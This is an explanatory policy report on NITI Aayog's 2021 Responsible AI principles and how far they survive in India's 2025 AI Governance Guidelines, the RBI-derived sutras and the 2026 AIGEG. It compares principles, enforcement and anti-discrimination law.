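# NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Principles and Their Influence on Later Indian AI Governance

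## What did NITI Aayog's Responsible AI papers propose?

NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the Indian government's policy think tank. The Union Cabinet created it by a resolution of 1 January 2015. According to its *Objectives and Features*, it gives strategic and technical advice to the central government and the states. It has no regulatory power. In 2021 it published two papers on how India should handle artificial intelligence. Part 1 of the *Approach Document for India* (NITI Aayog, 2021), published in February, set out seven principles for responsible AI. Part 2 (Satish and Syal, 2021), published in August, described how government, companies and universities might put the principles into practice. India's main AI policy document is now the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released in November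 2025.

In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog the job of setting up a national programme on AI. One result was NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018. Under the slogan "AI for All", the strategy promoted AI in health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It also called for guidelines on responsible use, on the grounds that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust.

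MeitY also had a claim to the field because it is the ministry that makes policy on information technology and the internet, and it administers the Information Technology Act, so it can issue rules that bind companies. In 2018 it set up four AI committees, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). By late 2019 its plans overlapped so much with NITI Aayog's that the government formed a panel under its principal scientific adviser to sort them out. Hunt (2019), in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*, reported that NITI Aayog had clearance for a budget of 70 billion rupees while MeitY was seeking 4 billion for its own programme. According to the trade-press report *MeitY gets go ahead to implement National AI Mission*, MeitY would run the national AI mission and NITI Aayog would help with planning and support. NITI Aayog was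 therefore writing principles for a field that MeitY was going to run.

### The seven principles

NITI Aayog addressed Part 1 to everyone who builds, buys, regulates or uses AI in India. The NITI principles, in the paper's order and close to its wording, are these:

1. Safety and reliability: AI should work as intended, with safeguards, monitoring throughout its life, and redress, care and compensation for people it unexpectedly harms.
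2. Equality: AI systems must treat people equally when their circumstances relevant to the decision are the same.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, deepen historic divisions such as caste, or unfairly shut people out of services. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable way to contest it.
4. Privacy and security: developers should protect the data they use for training and open it only to authorised people.
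5. Transparency: developers should record how a system is designed and how it works, and allow outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible".
6. Accountability: everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system answers for their own actions, and should assess its risks and impacts, set up an auditing process and handle grievances.
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony "in any way".

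Most of the practical requirements are in the text under safety and accountability, where NITI Aayog asked for compensation, impact assessments and an auditing process. Part 2 omits these when it restates the principles, probably to save space, and reduces accountability to a single sentence about stakeholders being responsible for their actions. A later committee that copied the principles from Part 2 would therefore have copied fewer duties.

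### The constitutional basis

According to NITI Aayog, the principles derive from the Constitution and the laws made under it. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law. Articles 15 and 16 forbid discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste and sex, though Article 15 also lets the state make special provision for disadvantaged groups. Article 21 protects life and personal liberty, and the courts have interpreted it to include rights to health care and privacy. Article 38 directs the state to reduce inequalities of income and status, but citizens cannot enforce it in court.

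What ties these articles together in Part 1 is "constitutional morality", a doctrine of the Indian courts. Under it, judges measure a law or practice against the values of the Constitution, including values that go beyond its literal text, and not against whatever most people happen to approve of. NITI Aayog described the doctrine as the basis for upholding minority rights against a majority, and cited two cases, *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, both of them challenges to the law that made gay sex a crime. (It credited both to the Supreme Court. The *Naz Foundation* ruling that relied on the doctrine came from the Delhi High Court, in 2009.)

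The paper's use of the Constitution is its most distinctively Indian feature. The principle of non-discrimination lists "religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth or residence", almost the same wording as Article 16. The Constitution's influence on the other principles is less clear. NITI Aayog never showed, article by article, how it derived them, and it is hard to see which article yields a principle about "positive human values". A ban on disturbing social harmony also fits badly with a doctrine meant to protect minorities from social disapproval.

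The other route to the principles ran through a catalogue of harms, which NITI Aayog sorted into two groups. System considerations arise from the way someone designs or deploys a particular AI system, and they affect the people about whom it makes decisions. Part 1 has seven:

- whether anyone understands the system well enough to deploy it safely
- whether people can get an explanation of a decision
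- bias
- wrongful exclusion from benefits
- accountability
- privacy
- security

Societal considerations arise from the spread of AI in general and affect even people who never interact with the system. The paper briefly covers only two, job losses and psychological profiling like Cambridge Analytica's. It does not cover artificial general intelligence.

India's public health insurance scheme is the best example of a system consideration handled well. The scheme uses AI to flag claims that look fraudulent. Because some flags will be wrong, a flag never stops a patient's treatment. Instead, the hospital waits for its money while state investigators look into the case. When the National Health Authority chose a vendor for the system, it reserved 8% of the evaluation score for the ability to reduce false positives and handle errors.

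### Part 2: rules in proportion to risk

Satish and Syal argued that no single set of rules can fit all AI because the danger depends on the use and the setting, so they recommended regulation in proportion to possible harm. If a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to hurt people, the government should scrutinise it more closely and make responsible practices mandatory. If the risk is low, self-regulation and awareness campaigns may be enough, perhaps with some structure for transparency and complaints. If the risk is unknown, regulators can test the use in a sandbox or a controlled deployment and observe the results. In each case, the assessment should cover the whole system, including the people who operate the software.

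Part 2 contains no test for distinguishing high-risk uses from low-risk ones, although its appendix describes several foreign schemes. Satish and Syal proposed that existing regulators, such as the securities regulator, keep overseeing AI in their own fields "for the time being", rather than asking for an AI law straight away. Legislation might follow as high-risk uses matured. They gave the law of evidence as an example. In their reading, its provisions on electronic evidence did not cover biometrics or predictive-policing algorithms, so Parliament might have to amend the law or write a new one.

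The papers gave the government four jobs, including regulation and policy. The policy work included updating the principles, funding research on how AI affects marginalised communities, opening up official data, and presenting India's views at international forums, in a debate the papers described as dominated by western concerns. The papers also proposed training officials at all levels and running campaigns to tell affected people about their rights and how to complain.

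The last job, procurement, gave the government its most direct influence, since it could set conditions on the AI it bought. Satish and Syal proposed model purchasing documents with terms on liability for using AI in violation of the principles. They also proposed expert committees for projects that needed them, but warned that more regulatory layers would be counterproductive.

The papers propose that the government require responsible AI practices from its own suppliers and possibly from anyone who deploys AI in a high-risk use. Other companies would be encouraged to set up internal ethics boards, use self-assessment guides and, if they wish, commission external audits. The papers suggest that start-ups put one member of the leadership team in charge of responsible AI. Universities and research institutes would teach ethics within AI courses and have their existing review boards cover AI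 research. The government might also ask for a statement of likely impact with every AI project it funds.

### The proposed council

To coordinate all this, Satish and Syal proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology (called a "Center" in one of the paper's diagrams) that would cover the whole digital sector. They wanted it to include experts in computer science and AI, law, the relevant economic sectors, the humanities and social sciences, the environment, national security and cybersecurity, and representatives of civil society, industry and standards bodies.

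The council would be advisory, with no power to inspect systems, give companies orders or fine anyone. It could publish research, write model guidelines, help ministries draft legislation, work out with sectoral authorities which uses count as high-risk, and steer regulators and states away from contradictory rules. Satish and Syal cited advisory bodies in Britain and Singapore as precedents, and worried openly that the council could become "another layer of unnecessary supervision". They left open who would appoint its members and which ministry, if any, would house it.

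Neither paper was binding. Part 2 uses the word "mandate", but as advice that a ministry, a regulator or Parliament would have had to turn into a rule.

### The 2020 drafts and their critics

NITI Aayog consulted on a slide draft of each paper before publishing it. The November 2020 draft of Part 2, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was tougher than the final paper in places, but not on the council. NITI Aayog called the council an "oversight body" in the draft but had already given it a purely advisory role, so the final paper changed the label more than the substance.

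Part 2 softened the draft mainly on enforcement. The draft suggested ethics committees for public-sector AI that would be accountable for enforcing the principles throughout a system's life. A committee would judge the potential for harm, recommend whether to approve the system, decide whether it needed an external audit, and make sure the organisation protected whistleblowers. Part 2 has only the expert committees for certain projects and doesn't mention whistleblowers. For high-risk private uses, the draft suggested checking compliance through self-declaration or an independent third-party audit, depending on the level of risk. Part 2 kept the idea of mandatory practices but dropped the means of checking them.

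Some readers found even the tougher draft weak. SFLC.in, a digital-rights group, objected in *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"* that without legislation, enforcement would take place in a "regulatory vacuum". Part 2 did not fill this gap. SFLC.in also objected that the draft did not clarify what remedies a citizen harmed by AI would have.

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, had more success with the draft of Part 1. That draft, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), only names the seven principles and bases them on a "core principle of ensuring AI is used beneficially". In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon argued for the centre that avoiding harm was too narrow a basis, and asked for AI systems "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights". Six months later, Part 1 had a new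 underlying principle, that AI systems be "designed in a manner that enables fundamental rights". NITI Aayog did not credit the centre, but the similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three may have read a slightly different version of the draft, as some slide numbers in their comments do not match the one on NITI Aayog's website.

Mohandas and colleagues also complained that the draft confused the users of a system, such as police officers running facial recognition, with the people they use it on. NITI Aayog had asked in the draft whether "users" could understand a decision, but changed this to "relevant stakeholders" in Part 1. Their boldest request was that the government consider a moratorium on AI in uses with a high potential for harm and unknown effects, including policing and the courts. Neither final paper contains a moratorium.

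### How to tell influence from resemblance

The case of the Centre for Internet and Society is persuasive because a distinctive phrase appears soon afterwards in a paper whose drafters had asked for comments. Tracing NITI Aayog's influence on later policy requires the same sort of evidence, which can take four forms.

The plainest evidence of influence is a later document that cites the NITI papers. MeitY's January 2025 draft guidelines did so, as The Wire reported, though a citation can be a courtesy and does not prove that anyone adopted the ideas. Shared wording is also evidence when the phrase is unusual. People can carry ideas from one committee to the next, and the acknowledgements in Part 1 help identify them. NITI Aayog thanked the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, MeitY and the Reserve Bank of India, among others. Influence can also be institutional,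 when the government sets up a body that does the job NITI Aayog had designed for its council.

Similar wording alone is weak evidence that NITI Aayog influenced a later document. Almost every list of AI principles includes safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, because the lists draw on the same sources. The best known are the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The G20, which includes India, endorsed a version the same year. NITI Aayog borrowed openly. Its partner on the project, the World Economic Forum (2020), described the approach as "drawing on similar global initiatives but grounded in the Indian legal and regulatory context". Even the central sentence on risk in Part 2, "the greater the potential for harm, the more stringent the requirements", comes from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, as the paper's appendix shows.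 An Indian document of 2025 with a similar sentence could have taken it from NITI Aayog, the German commission or the European Union. A mention of constitutional morality would be much stronger evidence of NITI Aayog's influence.

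## Which NITI Aayog principles survive in the 2025 Guidelines?

Two committees worked on the 2025 Guidelines over about two years. The first aligned its principles with NITI Aayog's. The second replaced that list with one that a Reserve Bank of India committee had written for the financial sector.

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Sood, and a subcommittee worked on governance guidelines. The Centre for Internet and Society says the subcommittee was formed on 9 November 2023. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a paper from a US–Indian business group, gives that date for the advisory group. The paper says the subcommittee was headed by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whom NITI Aayog had thanked in Part 1.

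MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report on 6 January 2025. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, by the lawyers Rishikaa and Singh (2025), summarises the draft's eight principles. Six have a clear counterpart among the NITI principles. The other two are "inclusive and sustainable innovation" and "digital by design governance", which means using technology to make AI systems comply with the law.

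NITI Aayog was only one source of the eight principles. According to the Internet Governance Project's *India's report on AI governance guidelines development* (2025), the subcommittee wanted to align its recommendations with the work of the OECD, NITI Aayog and NASSCOM, the association of Indian software companies. It is hard to tell which body supplied which principle. "Human-centred values" was an OECD heading in 2019. "Privacy and security" is a NITI Aayog heading, but Microsoft had used it in its own AI principles first. The Internet Governance Project thought several of the eight, including "do no harm", were too vague to be useful.

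### The switch to the Reserve Bank's principles

MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. In July 2025 it appointed a drafting committee chaired by Ravindran. Abhishek Singh of MeitY explained in the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) that AI was changing fast, so a second committee had to review the comments and "refine" the text. The committee replaced all eight principles, so "refine" understates how much it changed them.

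The replacements came from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025). (FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence.) The bank had announced its committee in December 2024 and published the report on 13 August 2025, when MeitY's drafting committee was already at work. The report calls its seven principles "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding statements. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ravindran's committee kept the seven headings and adapted the content for use outside finance:

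1. Trust is the Foundation: without trust, the benefits of AI will not arrive at scale.
2. People First: humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible", and should oversee them.
3. Innovation over Restraint: "all other things being equal", responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
4. Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that the outcomes do not discriminate against anyone.
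5. Accountability: responsibility depends on what an organisation does, the risk of harm and the due diligence conditions that apply to it.
6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations and disclosures, "to the extent technically feasible".
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should have safeguards, detect anomalies early and use resources sparingly.

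Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, sat on both the Reserve Bank's committee and MeitY's. Matthan (2025) wrote in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that MeitY's committee chose the seven principles unanimously, changed them slightly and kept their "pro-innovation tilt". Unanimity was easier to reach because four of the committee's eleven members (Matthan, Ravindran, Singh and Debjani Ghosh) had just helped to write the sutras.

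The Reserve Bank's influence on the 2025 Guidelines is well documented. Ravindran's committee credits the FREE-AI report by name and shares members with the committee that wrote it. Besides the sutras, the two texts share a description of innovation and risk mitigation as "seemingly competing" aims that are really complementary, and both sort their recommendations under six pillars.

The tilt toward innovation came from finance. The Reserve Bank of India committee surveyed banks, other lenders and financial technology companies, met firms from the sector, and decided to emphasize innovation in particular because of what it heard. India's general principles for AI, which also apply to hospitals, schools and the police, therefore began as a list shaped by what financial companies said they needed.

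Matthan also pointed out that the document contains a committee's recommendations, and that it is up to the government to review them and decide what to do. A government explainer from February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), was less careful, announcing that India "adopts" a framework based on the seven sutras. MeitY's next step, a consultation paper that the minister had promised for early November 2026, was still overdue a month later, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

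### The three lists compared

| Subject | NITI principles (2021) | January 2025 draft | Seven sutras (2025 Guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety and reliability | Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Fair treatment | Equality; Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity |
| Privacy | Privacy and security | Privacy and security | No principle |
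| Openness | Transparency | Transparency | Understandable by Design |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Human values | Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | Human-centred values and "do no harm" | People First |
| Innovation | No principle | Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Innovation over Restraint |
| Environment | No principle | Only through the UN's development goals, under innovation | Part of the safety sutra |
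| Compliance through technology | No principle | Digital by design governance | No principle, but a recommended method |
| Trust | A reason for having principles | No principle | Trust is the Foundation |
| Stated basis | The Constitution | Global and industry standards | The FREE-AI report |

Accountability is the only heading common to all three lists, but the duties under it have changed. The sutra omits the impact assessments, auditing and grievance handling that NITI Aayog had asked for. These appear later in the 2025 Guidelines, where the committee treats impact assessments and audits as ways for companies to show voluntary compliance. The committee is inconsistent on grievances. It recommends that the government "mandate" complaint procedures, but in its guidance for industry it only advises companies to create them.

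Non-discrimination also survives, in less detail. The sutra protects "anyone, including those from marginalised communities", but omits NITI Aayog's list of specific grounds, which included caste. The 2025 Guidelines mention caste only in the title of a statute in an annexure. Someone who tests a system for bias has to know which groups to compare, and the committee leaves that to a future framework for assessing risk in India.

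The change from transparency to Understandable by Design looks like a retreat because of the phrase about technical feasibility. But NITI Aayog had hedged too, with "to the extent possible". The bigger change is in who gets the information. In Part 1 NITI Aayog had replaced the "users" of its draft with "relevant stakeholders". The sutra goes back to "users and regulators". A job applicant whom a company's software rejects is neither. (The glossary of the 2025 Guidelines does define transparency as informing "relevant stakeholders", so the committee may not have intended the narrower meaning.)

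Privacy is no longer a separate principle in the 2025 Guidelines. The simplest explanation is that the Reserve Bank's list had no privacy principle to copy. Another possible explanation is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in 2023. India had no general data protection law when NITI Aayog wrote its list, and the drafting committee mostly treats privacy as a matter for the Act and for technical tools. However, the subcommittee kept a privacy principle in its January 2025 draft, after the Act had passed, and used it to tell developers to follow data protection law.

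The 2025 Guidelines also drop the constitutional basis. Ravindran's committee mentions "constitutional provisions" once, in a list of the kinds of law it considered, but does not discuss Article 14 or Article 21 or use the phrase "constitutional morality". This change probably came before the sutras. In Rishikaa and Singh's summary of the January 2025 draft, the closest equivalent is a line about respecting the rule of law, a phrase the OECD also uses.

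Some of the changes are improvements. NITI Aayog's principle of positive human values, with its ban on disturbing social harmony, was the vaguest of the seven and the easiest to abuse. People First replaces it with human oversight, which is more useful and appears by name in none of the NITI principles. The committee wants people to be able to review or override an AI system's output at critical points, before it does harm. The environmental part of the safety sutra is also new since 2021. It encourages developers to use smaller models, which is unusually concrete for a list of this kind.

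Innovation over Restraint is the addition that has drawn the most attention. Read strictly, it applies only when the bold option and the cautious one are equal in every other respect, which they rarely are. But the government's Press Information Bureau explainer omits this condition and lists as one of its "key takeaways" that the guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint. At the launch, however, Sood told reporters that the framework's guiding principle was "Do No Harm", which was a principle in the January 2025 draft but is not one of the sutras.

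The sutra differs most from NITI Aayog's approach when the risk of an AI use is unknown. Satish and Syal wanted regulators to test such uses in a sandbox or a controlled deployment. The 2025 committee recommends sandboxes too, but it asks regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and threats to life, livelihood or well-being. It also asks them to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary, so a company could usually go ahead with an untested product.

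### Citations and people

One of the 51 reference notes in the 2025 Guidelines cites a NITI Aayog paper, *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture* (DEPA, 2020). DEPA describes a way to share personal data using a digital token that records the person's consent. The notes don't cite either of the Responsible AI papers.

The committee gives DEPA as an example of the techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design so that compliance is partly automatic. It considers adapting DEPA so that developers can train AI on personal data in a way that others can audit. It also acknowledges that the privacy technology can make models perform worse and that DEPA does little to control what a model does after training. In October 2026, MeitY took the idea further by launching a handbook on DEPA for AI training, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing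 framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

This is documented influence from NITI Aayog, but it concerns data sharing, not the seven principles. Even this influence may not have reached the Guidelines through NITI Aayog, because Sharad Sharma, a member of both the subcommittee and the drafting committee, co-founded iSPIRT, a technology think tank that promotes techno-legal regulation. The committee also cites iSPIRT's material.

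A launch-day news report, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), stated that the committee had stripped away much of the work by NITI Aayog and the OECD on which the earlier draft was based. This is accurate about the acknowledgement of NITI Aayog, but less so about the OECD, whose definition of an AI incident the committee uses. The claim is harder to assess for the content, because the safety, fairness and accountability principles that remain would appear in almost any list of AI principles.

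"AI for All", the slogan of NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy, survives in the 2025 Guidelines without credit to NITI Aayog. In the preface, Sood attributes the "vision of AI for All" to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The attribution has some basis, since the prime minister chairs NITI Aayog.

The evidence from personnel is stronger than the evidence from citations, but it is mixed. Two members of the drafting committee held NITI Aayog titles in 2025, Ghosh as a distinguished fellow and Amlan Mohanty as a non-resident fellow. Neither title connects its holder to the 2021 papers, and Ghosh, a former president of NASSCOM, could equally have brought in that organisation's views. Ravindran is the better link because he contributed to NITI Aayog's work and headed the subcommittee that acknowledged it, although he also chaired the committee that left it out.

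So the committee knew the NITI principles and preferred others. A general reluctance to cite sources doesn't explain the omission, since the committee cites several of Mohanty's articles and work by Matthan and Ravindran.

### Did the rights go missing?

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, thinks the change of principles was harmful. In a statement carried by The Wire, it said the Guidelines repeat familiar ideas about responsible AI and add one new principle, innovation over restraint, which puts speed of deployment ahead of precaution and rights. It objected that the committee relies on self-regulation and existing law even when the state itself uses high-risk AI, such as in welfare and policing. During the consultation, it had asked for a constitutional grounding, stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination, and binding duties for high-risk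 systems.

The committee argues that voice-based AI services in many languages could help India's farmers, patients and people who cannot read, so delaying them would also do harm. The committee also argues that existing laws cover many of AI's harms, and that regulators can learn from voluntary measures which binding rules they need later. Ravindran told the press that the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want people to see the document as something that "throttles AI adoption in India", according to *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach*.

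The government responded to the criticism about high-risk systems in a December release, saying that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment" of such systems and that sectoral regulators remain responsible for enforcement (Press Information Bureau, 2025). This would be more convincing if the committee had defined high risk, but it left the government to classify risks.

Welfare is a good test of the two sides. Suppose a state's pension department uses software to compare databases and find people who no longer qualify. The software wrongly matches a widow to someone else's record, and her pension stops.

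The NITI principles cover well the case of a woman wrongly denied benefits by a department's record-matching system. Part 1 lists wrongful exclusion from benefits among the harms of AI. Under the safety principle, she should receive redress and compensation. The principle of non-discrimination gives her an affordable way to contest the decision. Accountability requires the department and its supplier to have assessed the system's impact in advance, and transparency lets outsiders examine how it matched the records. Articles 14 and 21 of the Constitution support these protections. However, NITI Aayog could not require the department to provide any of them.

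Under the sutras, the pensioner is better protected at the start, because a department that took People First seriously would have an official check the match before stopping her payment. She might then never lose her pension. If that failed, she could use a complaints procedure, which the committee describes in more detail than NITI Aayog did. The procedure should work in several languages, respond within a reasonable time and protect her from retaliation. Someone could also add her case to a proposed national database of AI incidents.

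After that, the sutras give her less. The committee wants organisations to learn from complaints and improve their products, but it does not mention compensation or say that she can challenge the decision itself. Its liability scheme takes due diligence into account, so a department that had tested its software carefully might owe her less. She also may not be entitled to an explanation if the "user" of the software is the official who runs it.

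Enforcement is a problem under both lists, especially for welfare. A bank's customer can turn to the Reserve Bank, which is independent of the bank. The 2025 Guidelines make government departments responsible for AI in their own fields, so the body that oversees the pension software could be the one that bought it. The widow could still petition a High Court, because the Constitution binds the state whether or not a policy paper mentions it. But she would have to find a lawyer and work out the argument without help from the Guidelines, whose annexure on how existing laws apply to AI harms covers deepfakes, market manipulation and biased hiring, but not the state wrongly refusing someone a benefit.

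## Did India's preference for voluntary rules over an AI law come from NITI Aayog?

India's preference for voluntary rules mostly did not come from NITI Aayog. NITI Aayog advised the government to leave AI to existing regulators at first, which it did. But NITI Aayog also wanted mandatory practices for dangerous uses, which the 2025 Guidelines put off. When MeitY explained why India had no AI law, it cited business and growth.

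The clearest official link between NITI Aayog and the question of a law is a written reply to the lower house of Parliament in April 2023. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, acknowledged AI's ethical risks and mentioned NITI Aayog's papers on responsible AI. He began the next sentence, quoted in Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*, with "However" and said the government was not considering a law. If the papers had been the reason for not legislating, "therefore" would have been the natural word. Vaishnaw seems to have cited them to show that the government was acting on the risks. He also credited the 2018 strategy with drawing attention to bias, privacy violations and unclear responsibility for harm, according to CIO Insider India's *The Government is not Considering any Law*.

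### Existing law first

Ravindran's committee concluded in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks. Laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the harms. Sector regulators would enforce these laws, and Parliament could amend them where they fall short.

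NITI Aayog had recommended much the same order in Part 2. It shared the committee's optimism about existing law, since it thought the Constitution and current statutes already addressed many of AI's risks, though some rules would need additions. Both wanted heavier duties for riskier uses.

This resemblance is weak evidence of NITI Aayog's influence. An annexure to the 2025 Guidelines describes the voluntary frameworks of Singapore and Japan, as well as Britain's approach, in which existing regulators apply general principles in their own fields. The committee could have taken the idea from any of them. Existing regulators are also left to handle AI by default when a government does nothing.

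The two approaches differ most on high-risk uses, for which NITI Aayog wanted mandatory practices. The 2025 committee discusses these uses under voluntary measures, which it defines as carrying no legal force or punishment. It thinks that AI in health or finance "may require additional safeguards", and that regulators may make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures. It doesn't give a date or a test for doing so.

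Until then, the committee relies on incentives and reputation. Companies that adopt voluntary safeguards might get access to sandboxes, government ratings, technical help or venture capital. Competitors and civil society would report companies that break their promises, and parliamentary committees could question them. This might work on a large company that cares about its reputation, but it seems less likely to work on a small vendor that sells software to a district office. The committee is firmer about the loss of control over AI systems. It recommends that the government "require" human oversight and other safeguards, especially in critical infrastructure.

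The 2025 committee's strangest omission is in procurement, which it discusses only as something officials need training in. The government could have imposed NITI Aayog's conditions on its own suppliers through contracts, without a new law, so a wish to avoid legislation can't explain why the committee dropped the idea.

The committee is much more specific about liability than NITI Aayog, which had mostly listed it as a topic for research. It recommends a graded system in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and how much care it took. It wants Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000 to define the roles of developers, deployers and users. Section 79 of that Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, provided the platform does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content. The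 committee thinks this immunity would not cover many AI systems, because they generate or modify content themselves, so an AI company could be more exposed to liability than a social network.

The committee also found a gap in the law against prenatal sex selection, and it never argued that existing law was enough for everything. It wants the government to review the sex-selection law because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

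### Would existing law protect a job applicant?

Hiring is a good test of the committee's position. Suppose a private company trains a CV-screening tool on the records of people it hired in the past, and the tool learns to mark down applicants who are unlike them. For discrimination of this kind, the committee's annexure lists four statutes:

- **Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016.** Section 3 forbids discrimination against disabled people in general, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. But section 20, the specific ban on discrimination in employment, binds only government establishments. Private employers have to publish an equal opportunity policy.
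- **Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019.** This fits the case best. Section 9 forbids discrimination in recruitment, and it applies to private companies.
- **Code on Wages, 2019.** Section 3 forbids sex discrimination in recruitment for the same or similar work. The government brought this part of the Code into force on 21 November 2025, about two weeks after it released the Guidelines. Until then, an equal pay law of 1976 protected women in recruitment.
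- **Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989.** This is a criminal law. It punishes people from outside these communities who obstruct a member from taking a job that is open to others. A prosecutor would have to apply a law written for the acts of people to a statistical pattern in software.

None of the four protects a Muslim applicant if the tool marks her down because of her name. They also don't protect applicants marked down for being older, coming from a particular region, or belonging to the Other Backward Classes, the official category for disadvantaged castes outside the Scheduled Castes. The 1989 Act also excludes Christian and Muslim Dalits, because a presidential order limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. The Constitution forbids religious discrimination in public jobs, but India has no general law against discrimination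 by private employers.

The committee calls its table illustrative, and the table does omit at least one useful statute. The HIV and AIDS Act of 2017 limits when employers can refuse someone a job for having HIV, though it would not help the Muslim applicant.

Even an applicant whom the law protects would struggle to prove her case, because she sees only the rejection and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act gives her no right to an explanation of an automated decision. Graded liability would not help applicants whom the statutes leave out. It divides responsibility between the developer and the employer only after one of them has broken a law, and in the Muslim applicant's case there may be no law that applies.

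The grounds listed in NITI Aayog's non-discrimination principle would have covered most of these people if the principle had been made binding.

### The council and what the government set up

NITI Aayog's proposed council, the AIGG in the 2025 Guidelines and the body that the government created in 2026 all had the job of coordinating policy. They differ in who belongs to them:

| | NITI Aayog's council (2021) | AIGG (proposed in 2025) | AI Governance and Economic Group (created in 2026) |
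|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Left open | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister |
| Members | Experts, industry, civil society, standards bodies | Ministries, regulators, advisory bodies | Two ministers and eight officials |
| Sector regulators | Work alongside it | Members | Not members |
| Independent of government | Yes | No | No |
| Role | Advice | Policy decisions and coordination | Policy coordination and strategy |
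| NITI Aayog | A partner on policy | Member, as an advisory body | Its chief executive is a member |

MeitY's order of 13 April 2026, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, created the third body. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the AIGEG as India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. The AIGEG can issue guidelines, but the order gives it no power to fine companies.

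Most of the order came from the committee's description of the AIGG, which six of the nine terms of reference repeat almost word for word. The other three concern jobs, and require the AIGEG to assess AI's effects on the labour market and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* and IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* both credit the Guidelines and the government's annual Economic Survey, which had called for an authority to align AI with "labour realities". Neither mentions NITI Aayog's council.

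The three categories depend on whether India has the data, skills, laws and capacity to retrain workers for a given use. NITI Aayog had wanted to sort uses by how much harm they could do. The two approaches could easily conflict, because a government may be well prepared to deploy software that is dangerous to the people it is used to assess.

The change of chair also matters because the minister who now leads the group studying AI's risks heads MeitY, which promotes AI through the IndiaAI Mission. One argument for this arrangement is that a cabinet minister can get other ministries to cooperate more easily than a scientific adviser can. Leaving out the Reserve Bank, the securities regulator and the other regulators is harder to defend, since one of the group's tasks is to coordinate regulators. IndiaAI's explanation is that they keep their roles in their own fields.

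The Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which MeitY created the same day, is closer to NITI Aayog's idea because it only gives advice, but its membership is much narrower. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) names the ministry's top civil servant as chair. The other members are Ravindran, the director of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives from three industry bodies, NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India (which NASSCOM founded) and the hardware makers' association MAIT. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported that MeitY described them as experts in academic research, industry and digital policy. The committee has no seats for civil society or the social sciences. The 2025 committee had also wanted experts in law and national security.

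Some of the council's remaining work falls to the AI Safety Institute, which already existed when the Guidelines came out. The committee wants it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes, but it would not enforce anything.

So the government now has bodies for most of the council's tasks, but not the independent forum where critics would have sat with officials. NITI Aayog has one of the ten seats on the main body. MeitY chairs and convenes that body, which leaves little doubt that MeitY won the 2019 contest.

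### Other reasons for the light touch

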